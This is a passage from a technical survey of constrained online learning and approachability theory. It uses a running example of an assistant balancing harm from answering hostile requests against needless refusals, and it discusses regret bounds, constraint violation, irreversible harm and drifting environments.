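The approachability proof doesn't give a practical strategy, because projecting onto the target set requires a usable description of the hull. Mannor and colleagues therefore give a second proof, in which the learner makes a calibrated forecast of the adversary's mixed action in each round and plays the hindsight action for that forecast.

Calibration ensures that the average penalty meets its limit, by the argument in the previous section. It also makes the average reward approach the average of $r^*(\hat q_t)$ over the forecasts. Because $r^c$ is convex and never above $r^*$,

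$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T r^*(\hat q_t) \;\ge\; r^c\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat q_t\Bigr),$$

and the average forecast approaches the true frequency $q$.

In the assistant's example, a forecaster that announces 0.4 in the first half and 0 in the second gives the assistant a reward of exactly 0.6875. If hostile requests were evenly spread, the forecaster could announce 0.2 throughout and still be calibrated, and the assistant would answer everything and earn 0.8. The more informative forecasts lead to a lower reward here because the assistant meets the limit separately for each forecast and never uses the slack from the harmless half. If the harmless half came first, an assistant that carried its slack forward could answer everything and still finish with average harm of 0.2.

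According to Mannor and colleagues, general approachability results give convergence at a rate of about $t^{-1/3}$, while the best conceivable rate is $t^{-1/2}$, and they left open whether this gap can be closed. They also knew of no efficient calibrated forecaster, so their experiment used simpler methods without the full guarantee.

In the experiment, a controller can put a computer's processor to sleep during each 16-millisecond interval. The reward is the fraction of the interval that the processor spends asleep, and the penalty is 1 if an interrupt arrives while it is asleep, because the user may then notice a delay. The data came from a 90-minute benchmark that simulates an average Windows user and contains more than 500,000 interrupts.

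Mannor and colleagues compared two methods. One puts exponential weights on the actions and applies a multiplier to the penalty, doubling the multiplier when the average penalty is over the limit and halving it otherwise. The other forecasts the next interrupt from a weighted average of past ones, with more weight on recent rounds. While the limit holds, it plays the action with the highest forecast reward among those that meet the constraint, and after a breach it minimises the forecast penalty. This forecaster is calibrated when there are two possible outcomes, but not in general, and here there were ten. It still earned more reward than the multiplier method at the same average penalty, which suggests that forecasting can help on ordinary data without full calibration. The experiment didn't test the worst case, because the interrupts came from a single recording and didn't depend on the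 controller's actions.

### Comparison with actions that are safe in every round

Most later work changes the benchmark. In constrained online convex optimisation, the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a bounded convex set, and the adversary then reveals a convex loss $f_t$ and a convex constraint $g_t(x) \le 0$. The usual benchmark is the best fixed point that satisfies the constraint in every round. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, attribute this choice to the 2009 impossibility result. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Memory and Predictions* (2026) calls it "a necessary compromise". That is too strong, since using the convex hull also avoids the impossibility result. Still, the every-round benchmark leads to simple algorithms with good rates.

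Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, were the first to obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$ together with positive violation of order $\sqrt T\log T$ without assuming strict feasibility. The best earlier bound on violation at that level of regret was of order $T^{3/4}$. Their method keeps a running total $Q_t$ of the positive violation and takes one gradient step per round on the combined loss

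$$\hat f_t(x) = f_t(x) + \lambda e^{\lambda Q_t}\,[g_t(x)]_+, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt T}.$$

The factor in front of the constraint acts as a multiplier that grows exponentially with past violations. It never falls, because safe rounds subtract nothing from $Q_t$.

The proof is short. Rescale the losses and constraints so that their slopes are at most $1/(2D)$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed points. Because the exponential function is convex, $e^{\lambda Q_t}$ rises in round $t$ by at most $\lambda e^{\lambda Q_t}[g_t(x_t)]_+$, which is the penalty term in the combined loss. The benchmark $x^*$ satisfies every constraint, so its own penalty term is always zero. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

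$$e^{\lambda Q_T} - 1 + \text{Regret}_T \;\le\; \text{regret on the combined losses} \;\le\; \sqrt T + \tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_T}.$$

The last step uses a standard regret bound for gradient descent with adaptive step sizes. Rearranging gives

$$\text{Regret}_T + \tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_T} \le \sqrt T + 1.$$

This bounds the regret directly. It also bounds the violation, because the rescaled regret is at least $-T/2$. The exponential is therefore at most of order $T$, and $Q_T$ is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

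The argument fails if $x^*$ meets the constraints only on average. In the rounds where $x^*$ violates them, its penalty term is positive, and the multiplier on that term may be large.

In the original units, if $G$ is the steepest slope of any loss or constraint, the regret is at most $2GD(\sqrt T+1)$ and the positive violation is at most $4GD\sqrt T\,\ln(2+4T)$. For the assistant, $G$ and $D$ are both 1, so after a million rounds the bounds per round are about 0.002 for regret and 0.061 for violation. The assistant has to learn after each round whether the request was hostile, even if it refused the request.

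Sinha and Vaze also tried the method on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a small neural network online to recognise legitimate transactions, under the constraint that it classify the frauds correctly. The area under its ROC curve was about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because a neural network makes the losses and constraints non-convex.

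Several papers have since improved or varied the rates:

- The 2024 method needs to know $T$ in advance, and its violation bound after $t$ rounds depends on $T$ rather than $t$. Sarkar and Sinha let the parameter $\lambda$ shrink over time, and obtain regret of order $\sqrt t$ and violation of order $\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors, at every round $t$.
- *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) reports that the same two authors later removed the logarithmic factor from the violation bound for problems of fixed dimension.
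- Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, accept more regret in exchange for less violation. For smooth functions, regret of order $T^{3/4}$ allows violation of order $T^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.
- Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier*, get violation below order $\sqrt T$ without giving up regret of order $\sqrt T$.

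The last result is consistent with a 2024 lower bound showing that regret and violation must both be of order $\sqrt T$ on some problem. That lower bound uses problems with at least as many dimensions as rounds, so it allows better rates in low dimension.

Requiring safety in every round can make the benchmark very weak, because a single round in which only one extreme action is safe restricts the benchmark to that action for the whole run. An intermediate assumption is that some fixed action meets the constraints over every window of $S$ consecutive rounds. Under this assumption, Sinha and Vaze bound the cumulative violation by order $\sqrt{ST}$ or $S$, whichever is larger, but only when there is no reward to maximise.

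### A guaranteed fraction of the best reward

Another approach keeps a demanding benchmark but guarantees only a fraction of its reward. It requires strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, which means that some mixed action satisfies every constraint in every round with a margin $\rho > 0$. For the assistant, always refusing causes no harm, so with a harm limit of 1/4 the margin is 1/4.

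Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, compare the learner with the best fixed action when there are no constraints at all. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and constraint values between −1 and 1. Against an oblivious adversary, their algorithm earns at least

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\text{OPT}$$

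minus a term of order $\sqrt T$, where OPT is the benchmark's total reward. The cumulative violation is also of order $\sqrt T$, again up to logarithmic factors. With $\rho = 0.25$ the fraction is a fifth. Even with the largest possible margin, $\rho = 1$, it is only a half.

The fraction comes from mixing the two strategies. Play the best action with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safe one otherwise. The best action exceeds a limit by at most 1 and the safe one stays under it by at least $\rho$, so the expected excess is at most

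$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1 \;-\; \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho \;=\; 0.$$

The mixture is therefore safe in every round and earns at least the stated fraction of the best reward. The learner doesn't know the best action in advance, but it can compete with this mixture as it can with any strategy that is safe in every round.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee a larger fraction. To see why, suppose one action always has reward 1 and constraint value 1, and the other always has reward 0 and constraint value $-\rho$. To keep the average constraint value at zero, the learner can play the first action in at most $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the rounds. If every constraint is a budget that the learner can spend but never earn back, the attainable fraction is slightly larger, at $\rho$. The assistant's harm limit is such a budget, so the assistant can guarantee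 a quarter.

The algorithm adjusts multipliers with gradient descent while a second algorithm picks actions, but ordinary no-regret algorithms are not enough here. Bernasconi and colleagues give an example with three phases in which the best action changes between the first two. A learner that follows the change builds up a lead over every fixed action. In the third phase, it can use up that lead by continuing to play actions that now violate the constraint, while its overall regret stays small. Algorithms with small regret on every interval of rounds solve this problem. The multipliers then stay below a constant multiple of $m/\rho$ for $m$ constraints, even though the algorithm doesn't know $\rho$.

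*A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) had already obtained the same fraction against a weaker benchmark, the best mixture that meets the constraints over the whole run. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) obtains it against a stronger benchmark that may change its action every round. Its learner sees the rewards and costs of the current request before acting, which the assistant cannot do. The learner never exceeds its budgets, and its cumulative violation of the other constraints is of order $\sqrt T$.

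### Constraints that hardly change

Both of these compromises apply in full even if the adversary barely interferes. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* keeps the original benchmark, the best mixed action that meets the constraints on average, and lets the guarantee weaken as the constraints become less stable. The paper measures the instability by a corruption level $C$. This is the total distance, over all rounds, between the expected constraint values and the fixed values that fit them best. For the assistant,

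$$C = \min_{c}\ \sum_{t=1}^T |q_t - c|,$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that request $t$ is hostile. Ordinary randomness in the requests doesn't count as corruption, and the rewards may vary arbitrarily.

If strict feasibility holds and the learner observes the reward and constraint values of every action after each round, both its regret and its positive violation are of order $\sqrt T + C$, up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know $C$. In each round, it keeps only the mixed actions that might meet the constraints according to the averages so far, allowing for sampling error, and runs a no-regret algorithm on those.

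Corruption can push the best mixed action out of this set. However, a mixture of it with the safe strategy remains inside if the best action has weight

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\rho}{\rho + 2C/t}.$$

The same technique produced the fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$, but here the weight approaches 1 as the evidence accumulates. The total reward lost to the safe strategy is at most about $(2C/\rho)\log_2 T$.

Suppose 20% of requests are hostile in all but 1,000 of a million rounds, and 40% are hostile in those 1,000. Then $C$ is at most 200, which is small compared with $\sqrt T = 1{,}000$. If the adversary instead makes 40% of requests hostile for half of the run and none for the other half, $C$ is 200,000. Under this pattern $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound gives no guarantee, which the 2009 result shows is unavoidable in general.

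The constants are large. For the milder case, with two actions and $\rho = 0.25$, the explicit regret bound is still about 0.35 per round after a million rounds, mostly because of logarithmic factors in the $\sqrt T$ term. If the learner sees only the results of its own actions, the regret bound increases to order $\sqrt T + C\sqrt T$, while the violation bound stays the same order. The paper conjectures, without proof, that some increase in regret is unavoidable.

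When the constraints are independent draws from one fixed distribution, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* obtains regret of order $\sqrt T$ and cumulative violation of order $\sqrt T\log T$ without assuming strict feasibility. Its benchmark must satisfy the constraints in expectation. According to the paper, an algorithm designed for the every-round benchmark gives a weaker guarantee on such data, because it competes only with actions that are safe for every draw.

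### One stream of requests, several benchmarks

"Regret" refers to different comparisons in different papers, which is why some prove that sublinear regret and sublinear violation are incompatible and others achieve both at a rate of $\sqrt T$. One example is the assistant with a limit of 1/4 on average harm, in a long run where a fifth of all requests are hostile.

| Benchmark | Average reward of the benchmark | Can the assistant match it in the long run? |
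|---|---|---|
| Best fixed $p$ that meets the limit on average | 0.80 | Not against every adversary, but yes if $C$ grows more slowly than $T$ |
| Convex hull of the reward-in-hindsight | 0.69 | Yes |
| Best fixed $p$ that meets the limit in every round | 0.20 | Yes |
| A fifth of the best unconstrained reward | 0.16 | Yes |

In the third row, the assistant must respect the limit even in rounds where the request is certain to be hostile, so $p$ can be at most 1/4. If every request is instead hostile with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the constraint on expected harm is the same in every round, and the assistant can match the 0.80 in the first row. An algorithm for the every-round benchmark that observes only the realised requests still guarantees only 0.20.

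In games with finitely many actions, the every-round benchmark never exceeds the hull. A mixed action that is safe against every column earns a reward that is linear in $q$ and never above $r^*$, and any linear function that stays below $r^*$ in this way lies on or below the hull. The every-round benchmark is still useful, though weaker, because it comes with faster rates, a single gradient step per round and a bound on positive violation, while the hull guarantee controls only the average penalty.

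## Harm that an average does not control

An average can stay within its limit even if all the harm happens in one stretch. Suppose the assistant has a limit of 1/4 on each average cost and answers 1,000 requests, of which the first 750 are harmless and the last 250 are hostile. Average harm is zero for the first 750 rounds, then rises to exactly 1/4 in the last round. The average costs are in the target set after every round, and the projection strategy allows any action while they are there. Blackwell's guarantee holds throughout, even though the assistant answers 250 hostile requests in a row.

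The multiplier rule does better on this sequence, although its guarantee also covers only the average. After a long safe spell, it refuses at least three hostile requests for each one it answers, so it answers at most 63 of the 250.

### What a bound on positive violation adds

Positive violation counts only the excess over the limit in each round, so safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones and the concentrated harm is detected. The assistant exceeds the limit by 0.75 in each of the last 250 rounds, for a total of 187.5. If it had instead faced 1,000 hostile requests and answered each with probability 1/4, the expected total harm would also have been 250, but the positive violation would have been zero.

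A bound of order $\sqrt T$ can still permit a long run of answers to hostile requests. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. If we ignore constants, this permits 1,333 consecutive rounds in which the assistant is certain to answer a hostile request. Constants make the bound for Sinha and Vaze's 2024 algorithm about 61 times larger.

After each gradient step, a later algorithm by Vaze and Sinha projects the result onto the set of points that satisfy every constraint seen so far. In the assistant's game, the first hostile request reveals that $p$ must be at most 1/4, and the algorithm never exceeds this limit again. Its total positive violation is therefore at most 0.75, however long the run. However, from then on it also answers at most a quarter of harmless requests.

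With more dimensions, the allowed region can shrink in many small steps. Balasundaram and colleagues prove that the total violation in two dimensions is at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$, which is 400 over a million rounds if $G$ and $D$ are both 1. In their proof, each violation removes either some area or some perimeter from the allowed region, which has only a finite amount of each.

For higher dimensions, the best known bound is of order $\sqrt T$. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) constructs an adversary that forces OGD+Projection to a total violation of order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ in $d$ dimensions. The adversary steers the learner to a point near the edge of the allowed region, reveals a constraint that cuts off that point, and repeats. The exponent is 1/4 in two dimensions and approaches 1/2 as $d$ grows. Another algorithm might do better.

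An algorithm that keeps its total constraint violation below a constant can still commit one serious violation. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems with deadlines, where such an algorithm can miss a deadline in some time slot.

### Limits that hold in every round

If $q$ can change arbitrarily, the assistant can keep expected harm within 1/4 in every round only by always answering with probability at most 1/4. Average needless refusal can then reach 3/4. To do better, the assistant needs some assumption about the constraint.

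Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, assume that the constraint function is unknown but fixed, while an adversary picks the losses and the context of each decision. The learner must start with a class of functions that contains the true constraint, and with some actions that are safe whichever function in the class is the true one. It also gets a noisy measurement of the constraint's value after each action. Each round then works as follows:

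1. The learner keeps every candidate function that fits the measurements so far, allowing for error.
2. It forms an optimistic set of actions, which at least one remaining candidate allows, and a pessimistic set, which all of them allow.
3. A no-regret algorithm proposes an action from the optimistic set.
4. The learner converts the proposal into an action from the pessimistic set and plays that.

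As the learner rules out candidates, the optimistic set shrinks and the pessimistic set grows. Suppose 40% of requests are hostile in every round. The assistant could then safely answer with any probability up to 0.625, but at first it knows only that $q$ is between 0 and 1.

| Values of $q$ that fit the evidence | Optimistic set | Pessimistic set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $p \le 1$ | $p \le 0.25$ |
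| 0.30 to 0.50 | $p \le 0.833$ | $p \le 0.5$ |
| 0.38 to 0.42 | $p \le 0.658$ | $p \le 0.595$ |

When the constraint is linear, step 4 scales the proposal down until it is in the pessimistic set. In the second row, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.5. With high probability, every action in the run is safe. If the losses are also linear, regret is of order $(d/b)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, where $b$ is the radius of the initial safe set (1/4 for the assistant). The best earlier regret bound for this setting was of order $T^{2/3}$.

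The initial safe actions also have to be informative. If one harmful answer could do an unlimited amount of harm, only refusing every request would be certain to be safe. But refused requests cause no harm whatever the true figure is, so measuring that harm would never narrow down the figure, and the assistant would refuse forever. Sridharan and Yoo prove more generally that if perfect knowledge of the known safe actions doesn't reveal any better ones, no algorithm that is safe in every round can have vanishing regret. The obstacle disappears if only the long-run total matters, because the learner can then play the optimistic proposals directly and learn from its violations.

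*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) lets the constraint change by at most $\delta$ per round. Its simplest method tightens the previous round's constraint by $\delta$ and plays the best action under it for the previous round's loss. The constraint can't have risen by more than $\delta$, so the action is still safe. If $q$ was 0.4 in the last round and can move by at most 0.01, the assistant needs $0.4p + 0.01 \le 0.25$, so it can answer with probability up to 0.6.

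This method requires a safe first action and, in every round, some action that is safe with a margin. For strongly convex losses, its regret bound grows in proportion to $T$ if $\delta$ stays constant, so the bound guarantees vanishing regret only if changes are slower in longer runs.

All these limits apply to expected harm, so the assistant will still answer some hostile requests. That may be acceptable if each answer does a little temporary harm, but not if a single answer does permanent harm.

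### When one round fixes the rest

In *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games*, Flesch, Laraki and Perchet (2016) study repeated games in which some actions end play. Once either player uses such an action, that round's payoff repeats in every later round.

Suppose that in the assistant's game, answering a hostile request might reveal a password, causing one unit of harm in every round from then on. If the assistant refuses, the attacker leaves and there are no further losses. After a harmless request, the game continues.

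The projection strategy fails here. Suppose the assistant begins by refusing a harmless request. Needless refusal is then over its limit and harm is not, so the strategy is certain to answer the next request. If that request is hostile, average harm tends to 1. In the ordinary game, the assistant would correct this by refusing more often later, but here it has no more decisions to make.

Flesch and colleagues give three conditions for weak approachability, in which the learner knows the number of rounds in advance. Their target applies to the expected average payoff. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two sides' mixed actions, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be lists of non-negative weights on the learner's and the adversary's actions. These weights represent chances of ending the game that are negligible in one round but add up over many. Write $e(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the total weight on pairs of actions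 that end the game, and $\ell_e(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the sum of those pairs' payoffs, multiplied by their weights. The conditions concern the quantity

$$A = \frac{\ell(x,y) + \ell_e(\alpha,y) + \ell_e(x,\beta)}{1 + e(\alpha,y) + e(x,\beta)},$$

which averages the payoff while play continues with the payoffs at which it might end. The learner tries to bring $A$ to the target set $S$, and the adversary tries to keep it away. Each condition holds if the learner can reduce the distance to zero, given the order in which the two sides choose.

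| Condition | Order of choices | Relation to weak approachability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversary picks $y$, learner picks $x$ and $\alpha$, adversary picks $\beta$ | Sufficient |
| 2 | Adversary picks $y$, learner picks $x$, adversary picks $\beta$, learner picks $\alpha$ | Neither sufficient nor necessary in general |
| 3 | Adversary picks $y$ and $\beta$, learner picks $x$ and $\alpha$ | Necessary |

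If only the learner can end the game, all three conditions are equivalent to Blackwell's ordinary response condition. If only the adversary can end it, as in the password example, the sufficient condition is simpler. It requires that, for every mix of the adversary's continuing actions, the learner has one reply that puts the payoff in $S$ both against that mix and against each game-ending action.

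To keep both costs within a limit $\varepsilon$, the assistant would need $p \le \varepsilon$ in case the request is hostile and $1-p \le \varepsilon$ in case it is harmless, so the sufficient condition holds only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2. The necessary condition is the same as in the ordinary game, so it holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/4.

The smallest limit that the assistant can guarantee lies in between. When a fraction $s$ of the rounds remains, a permanent harm can add at most $s$ to the average, so the assistant can answer with probability $\varepsilon/s$, or with certainty once $s$ is below $\varepsilon$. If every request is harmless, average needless refusal is $1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is within the limit $\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.318. If the assistant doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can't use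 this schedule, and the smallest limit it can guarantee is 1/2, the same as in a single round. In this case, irreversibility removes the whole advantage of repeated play.

Flesch and colleagues give an example in which the payoff is a single number and the target is zero. In the assistant's game, that number would be harm minus needless refusal. The example meets the necessary condition, but they prove that if future rounds count almost as much as the present one, the adversary can always keep the expected payoff more than $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, away from zero.

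The guarantee of 1/2 covers only the expected average harm. The assistant answers the hostile request with probability 1/2, and the harm is permanent if it answers and zero if it refuses. If the actual average must meet the limits with near certainty and the number of rounds is unknown, the learner can use only actions that meet them against every game-ending action. For any limit on harm below 1, it must therefore refuse everything. In Blackwell's original game, by contrast, the same convex sets can be guaranteed for the expected and actual averages.

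### When the learner doesn't know which actions are irreversible

Quitting games assume the learner knows the payoffs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which without trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward.

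A small average risk can still make catastrophe almost certain over many rounds. If the chance of catastrophe is $1/\sqrt T$ in each of $T$ rounds, the average risk approaches zero as $T$ grows. But with a million rounds, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{-1000}$. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* therefore multiplies the per-round chances of avoiding catastrophe instead of adding up losses. Its learner asks a mentor for help when the current situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action the learner is considering.

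The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question goes to zero. Both results assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations and that the mentor's policy comes from a class learnable in the ordinary online setting. Without the second assumption, any algorithm that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

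The supervision can still be heavy. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For $n = 10$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 720,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Limits that really are rates

For many limits, though, the average is the right thing to control. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* lists advertising budgets, portfolio risk, power use in wireless networks and fairness in recommendations. The same is true of needless refusals, a monitor's false alarms, spending on computation and error rates for groups of users. One false alarm does little damage, and a day with few of them makes up for a day with many.

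Timing can still matter, because reviewers who can handle 50 false alarms a day can't handle a year's worth, 18,250, in one day. The operator can restart the projection strategy at regular intervals so that each window has its own guarantee, but the guarantee is looser for shorter windows. For the assistant, the bound on average expected harm is about 0.35 in a window of 100 rounds and 0.58 in a window of 10.

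A limit on average harm is the wrong kind of rule for actions such as helping someone build a weapon or deleting a user's only backup, because good behaviour afterwards doesn't undo the damage. It is safer to remove such actions before the averaging algorithm chooses. The quitting-game results support this design. When only the adversary can end the game and the number of rounds is unknown, a convex target set is approachable in expectation exactly when it passes Blackwell's ordinary test with the learner restricted to mixed actions whose permanent outcomes are all in the set. After removing actions, the operator has to check the remaining limits again, because the removal can make them infeasible.

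## Environments that drift

Blackwell's guarantee holds for every sequence of requests, so it covers changes in how the adversary plays. The bound on the distance to the target set is the same whether the share of hostile requests rises from 5% to 50% over a year, varies with the seasons or jumps overnight, because the proof does not require one round to resemble another.

Drift can still undermine the guarantee by changing the game. The proof assumes that the payoff table is correct and has a column for everything the adversary can do, and that the limits are jointly feasible.

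### What drift can break

Suppose that from some point on, users make only a new kind of request that the harm monitor scores as harmless, although each answer does one unit of harm. Every refusal is then recorded as needless, so the assistant must answer at least three quarters of these requests in the long run to keep recorded needless refusal within 1/4. Its recorded averages are in the target set, but its true average harm is at least 3/4.

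Running more rounds doesn't correct for scoring errors, because the true average payoff equals the recorded average plus the average scoring error. If the monitor misses one unit of harm in 5% of rounds, the true average harm can exceed its limit by 0.05 however long the run lasts.

The table may also lack a column for some type of request, even if the monitor scores everything correctly. Suppose some requests combine a legitimate question with a dangerous one, so that answering does one unit of harm and refusing counts as one needless refusal. The assistant's safe reply protects it only against purely hostile and purely harmless requests. When both costs exceed their limits by $\lambda$, the weighted cost of a mixed request is $\lambda$, twice the allowance of $\lambda/2$. No other reply does better, because the two costs of a mixed request always add up to 1. For the same reason, if such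 requests keep coming, at least one average cost ends up at 1/2 or more. A short spell does less damage. By the result of Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues on unsafe actions, 100 such rounds raise the bound on the distance after a million rounds from about 0.001 to about 0.015.

Limits can also become infeasible while the table stays the same, if the operator chose them from past data instead of applying Blackwell's test. An operator who has seen 5% hostile requests might set a limit of 0.1 on each cost. The assistant can meet both limits as long as $q(1-q)$ is at most 0.1, where $q$ is the hostile share, so it can handle a share of up to about 11.3%. If the share rises to 20%, the lowest common limit it can meet is 0.16.

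The problem is harder when the assistant reads the requests, because there is no short list of possible texts. Suppose each request has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to do nearly as well as the best threshold for separating hostile requests from harmless ones. The adversary can always pick a score between the highest one it has labelled harmless and the lowest one it has labelled hostile, then choose the new label by a coin flip. The learner is wrong half of the time, yet some threshold fits every label, so the learner's regret grows like $T/2$.

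*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies which restrictions on drift make learning possible again. One sufficient restriction is that inputs rare under some fixed reference distribution stay rare as the distribution drifts. The adversary then can't keep choosing inputs in the shrinking gap between the two labels. For linear classifiers, learning is possible exactly when it is possible for thresholds along each direction. One algorithm succeeds in all these cases without being given the restriction.

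### Guarantees over every interval

Even when the game stays the same, an average over the whole run can hide a bad month. The reduction from approachability to regret also works on any interval $I$ of rounds, because the assistant's action is safe in the current direction in every single round. With $\bar g_I$ for the average excess on the interval,

$$|I|\cdot\text{dist}(\bar g_I, C) \le \text{Regret}_I.$$

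An algorithm for choosing directions that has low regret on every interval therefore keeps the costs near their limits on every interval.

The multiplier rule with a constant step size is enough for one chosen window length. If the rule caps the length of the multiplier vector at 1, its regret on any window of $\tau$ rounds is at most $1/\eta + \eta G^2\tau/2$. With limits of 1/4, the assistant's $G$ is about 0.79. A step size of 0.113 then keeps average expected harm at or below about 0.32 in every window of 250 rounds, whereas the projection strategy could answer 250 hostile requests in a row. This step size weakens the guarantee for the whole run. Over a million rounds, it bounds the average excess by about 0.035, compared with 0.001 for a step size tuned to the full length.

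Strongly adaptive algorithms handle all window lengths at once. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) measures them by the largest regret on any interval of length $\tau$:

$$\max_{s}\left(\sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1} f_t(u)\right).$$

For any fixed alternative $u$, the regret over an interval of $\tau$ rounds may exceed the best possible bound for $\tau$ rounds only by factors logarithmic in $T$, the total number of rounds. An older measure, adaptive regret, uses a single bound for intervals of every length. In the worst case that bound is at least of order $\sqrt T$, so in a run of a million rounds it is uninformative about intervals shorter than about 1,000 rounds.

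*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) gives a method for converting any low-regret algorithm into a strongly adaptive one. The method divides time into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and starts a fresh copy of the algorithm on each block. A second algorithm combines the copies and gives more weight to those that have done well since they started. Any interval splits into a small number of these blocks, so some copy always began recently enough to suit current conditions. About 20 copies are active at a time in a run of a million rounds. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) reports that Hazan and Seshadhri's first method, from 2007, needed $T$ copies.

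The regret on an interval of length $\tau$ is of order $\sqrt\tau\log T$. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average excess in a million-round run is about 0.14 for windows of 10,000 rounds. For windows of 250 rounds it is about 0.87, which is too large to be useful. An operator who knows which window matters is better off with the tuned step size.

Interval guarantees can also be impossible when gathering information adds to the learner's losses. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) considers a learner that has to check how a changing system currently behaves. Doing well on short intervals requires frequent checks, but the losses from these checks become excessive over the whole run. The paper proves that no algorithm in this setting can have regret of order $|I|^{1-\gamma}$ on all intervals $I$ at once, for any $\gamma > 0$. An operator who has to pay reviewers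 to find needless refusals faces a similar trade-off.

### Lower costs against a mild adversary

If 5% of requests are hostile in every round, an assistant that knew this would answer with probability 0.95 and hold average harm and the rate of needless refusals to 0.0475 each. The projection strategy guarantees only that each is at most 0.25. Average harm couldn't exceed 0.05 here under any strategy, but the projection strategy might needlessly refuse a quarter of all requests.

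Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2014), in *Opportunistic Approachability and Generalized No-Regret Problems*, look for strategies that exploit a mild adversary without knowing in advance that it is mild. They start from a response function, which gives the action the learner would play if it knew $q$. For the assistant, this action is $p = 1-q$, which makes both costs $q(1-q)$. Suppose the adversary's mixed actions stay, on average, close to a convex set $Q$. An opportunistic strategy then brings the average payoff to the convex hull of the payoffs the response function produces for $q$ in $Q$, with a technical adjustment where the response function is discontinuous. If $q$ stays at 0.05, both costs approach 0.0475. If it drifts between 0.02 and 0.1, both end up at or below 0.09. If $Q$ contains every $q$, the ordinary limit of 1/4 still holds.

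The strategy responds to calibrated forecasts, as in the earlier reduction from forecasting to constraints. Each forecast must match the average of the true values of $q$ over the rounds on which it is made. If those values are all in $Q$, so is their average, because $Q$ is convex. The forecasts therefore converge to $Q$, even though the forecaster isn't given $Q$.

In the assistant's game, a stronger bound holds however unevenly hostile requests arrive. Apart from calibration error, each cost is the average of $\hat q(1-\hat q)$ over the forecasts. This function is concave, so the average is at most $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the overall share of hostile requests. With the deterministic forecaster that has smooth calibration error of order $\sqrt T$, an overall share of 5% keeps both expected costs below about 0.055 after a million rounds. The operator's limits of 0.1 fail Blackwell's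 test, but the assistant meets them in the long run whenever the overall hostile share is below 11.3%.

When the assistant maximises reward under a harm limit, the order of the requests does matter. In this setting, Bernstein and colleagues show that the assistant can attain the reward-in-hindsight if the adversary keeps to one mixed action, and its convex hull otherwise.

An operator who sees only individual requests can't observe mixed actions, so Bernstein and colleagues also define mildness by the frequencies in successive blocks of rounds. Under this definition, very accurate forecasts can be harmful. In one example, the learner wants the average of a scalar payoff to be at least 1 in absolute value. The learner gets 2 if both sides play their first action, −2 if both play their second, and 0 otherwise. The opponent repeats a fixed pattern, playing its first action two thirds of the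 time. If the forecaster always gives that action probability 2/3, the learner plays its own first action every time and averages 4/3. If the forecaster predicts each action perfectly, the learner averages only 2/3, because gains and losses partly cancel. Bernstein and colleagues therefore use a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities change more and more slowly.

### A faster opportunistic algorithm

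Calibrated forecasting becomes very slow when the adversary has many possible actions. Marinov, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability*, avoid it by dividing the run into epochs of equal length:

1. At the start of an epoch, an outer no-regret algorithm chooses a direction in which the average payoff should improve.
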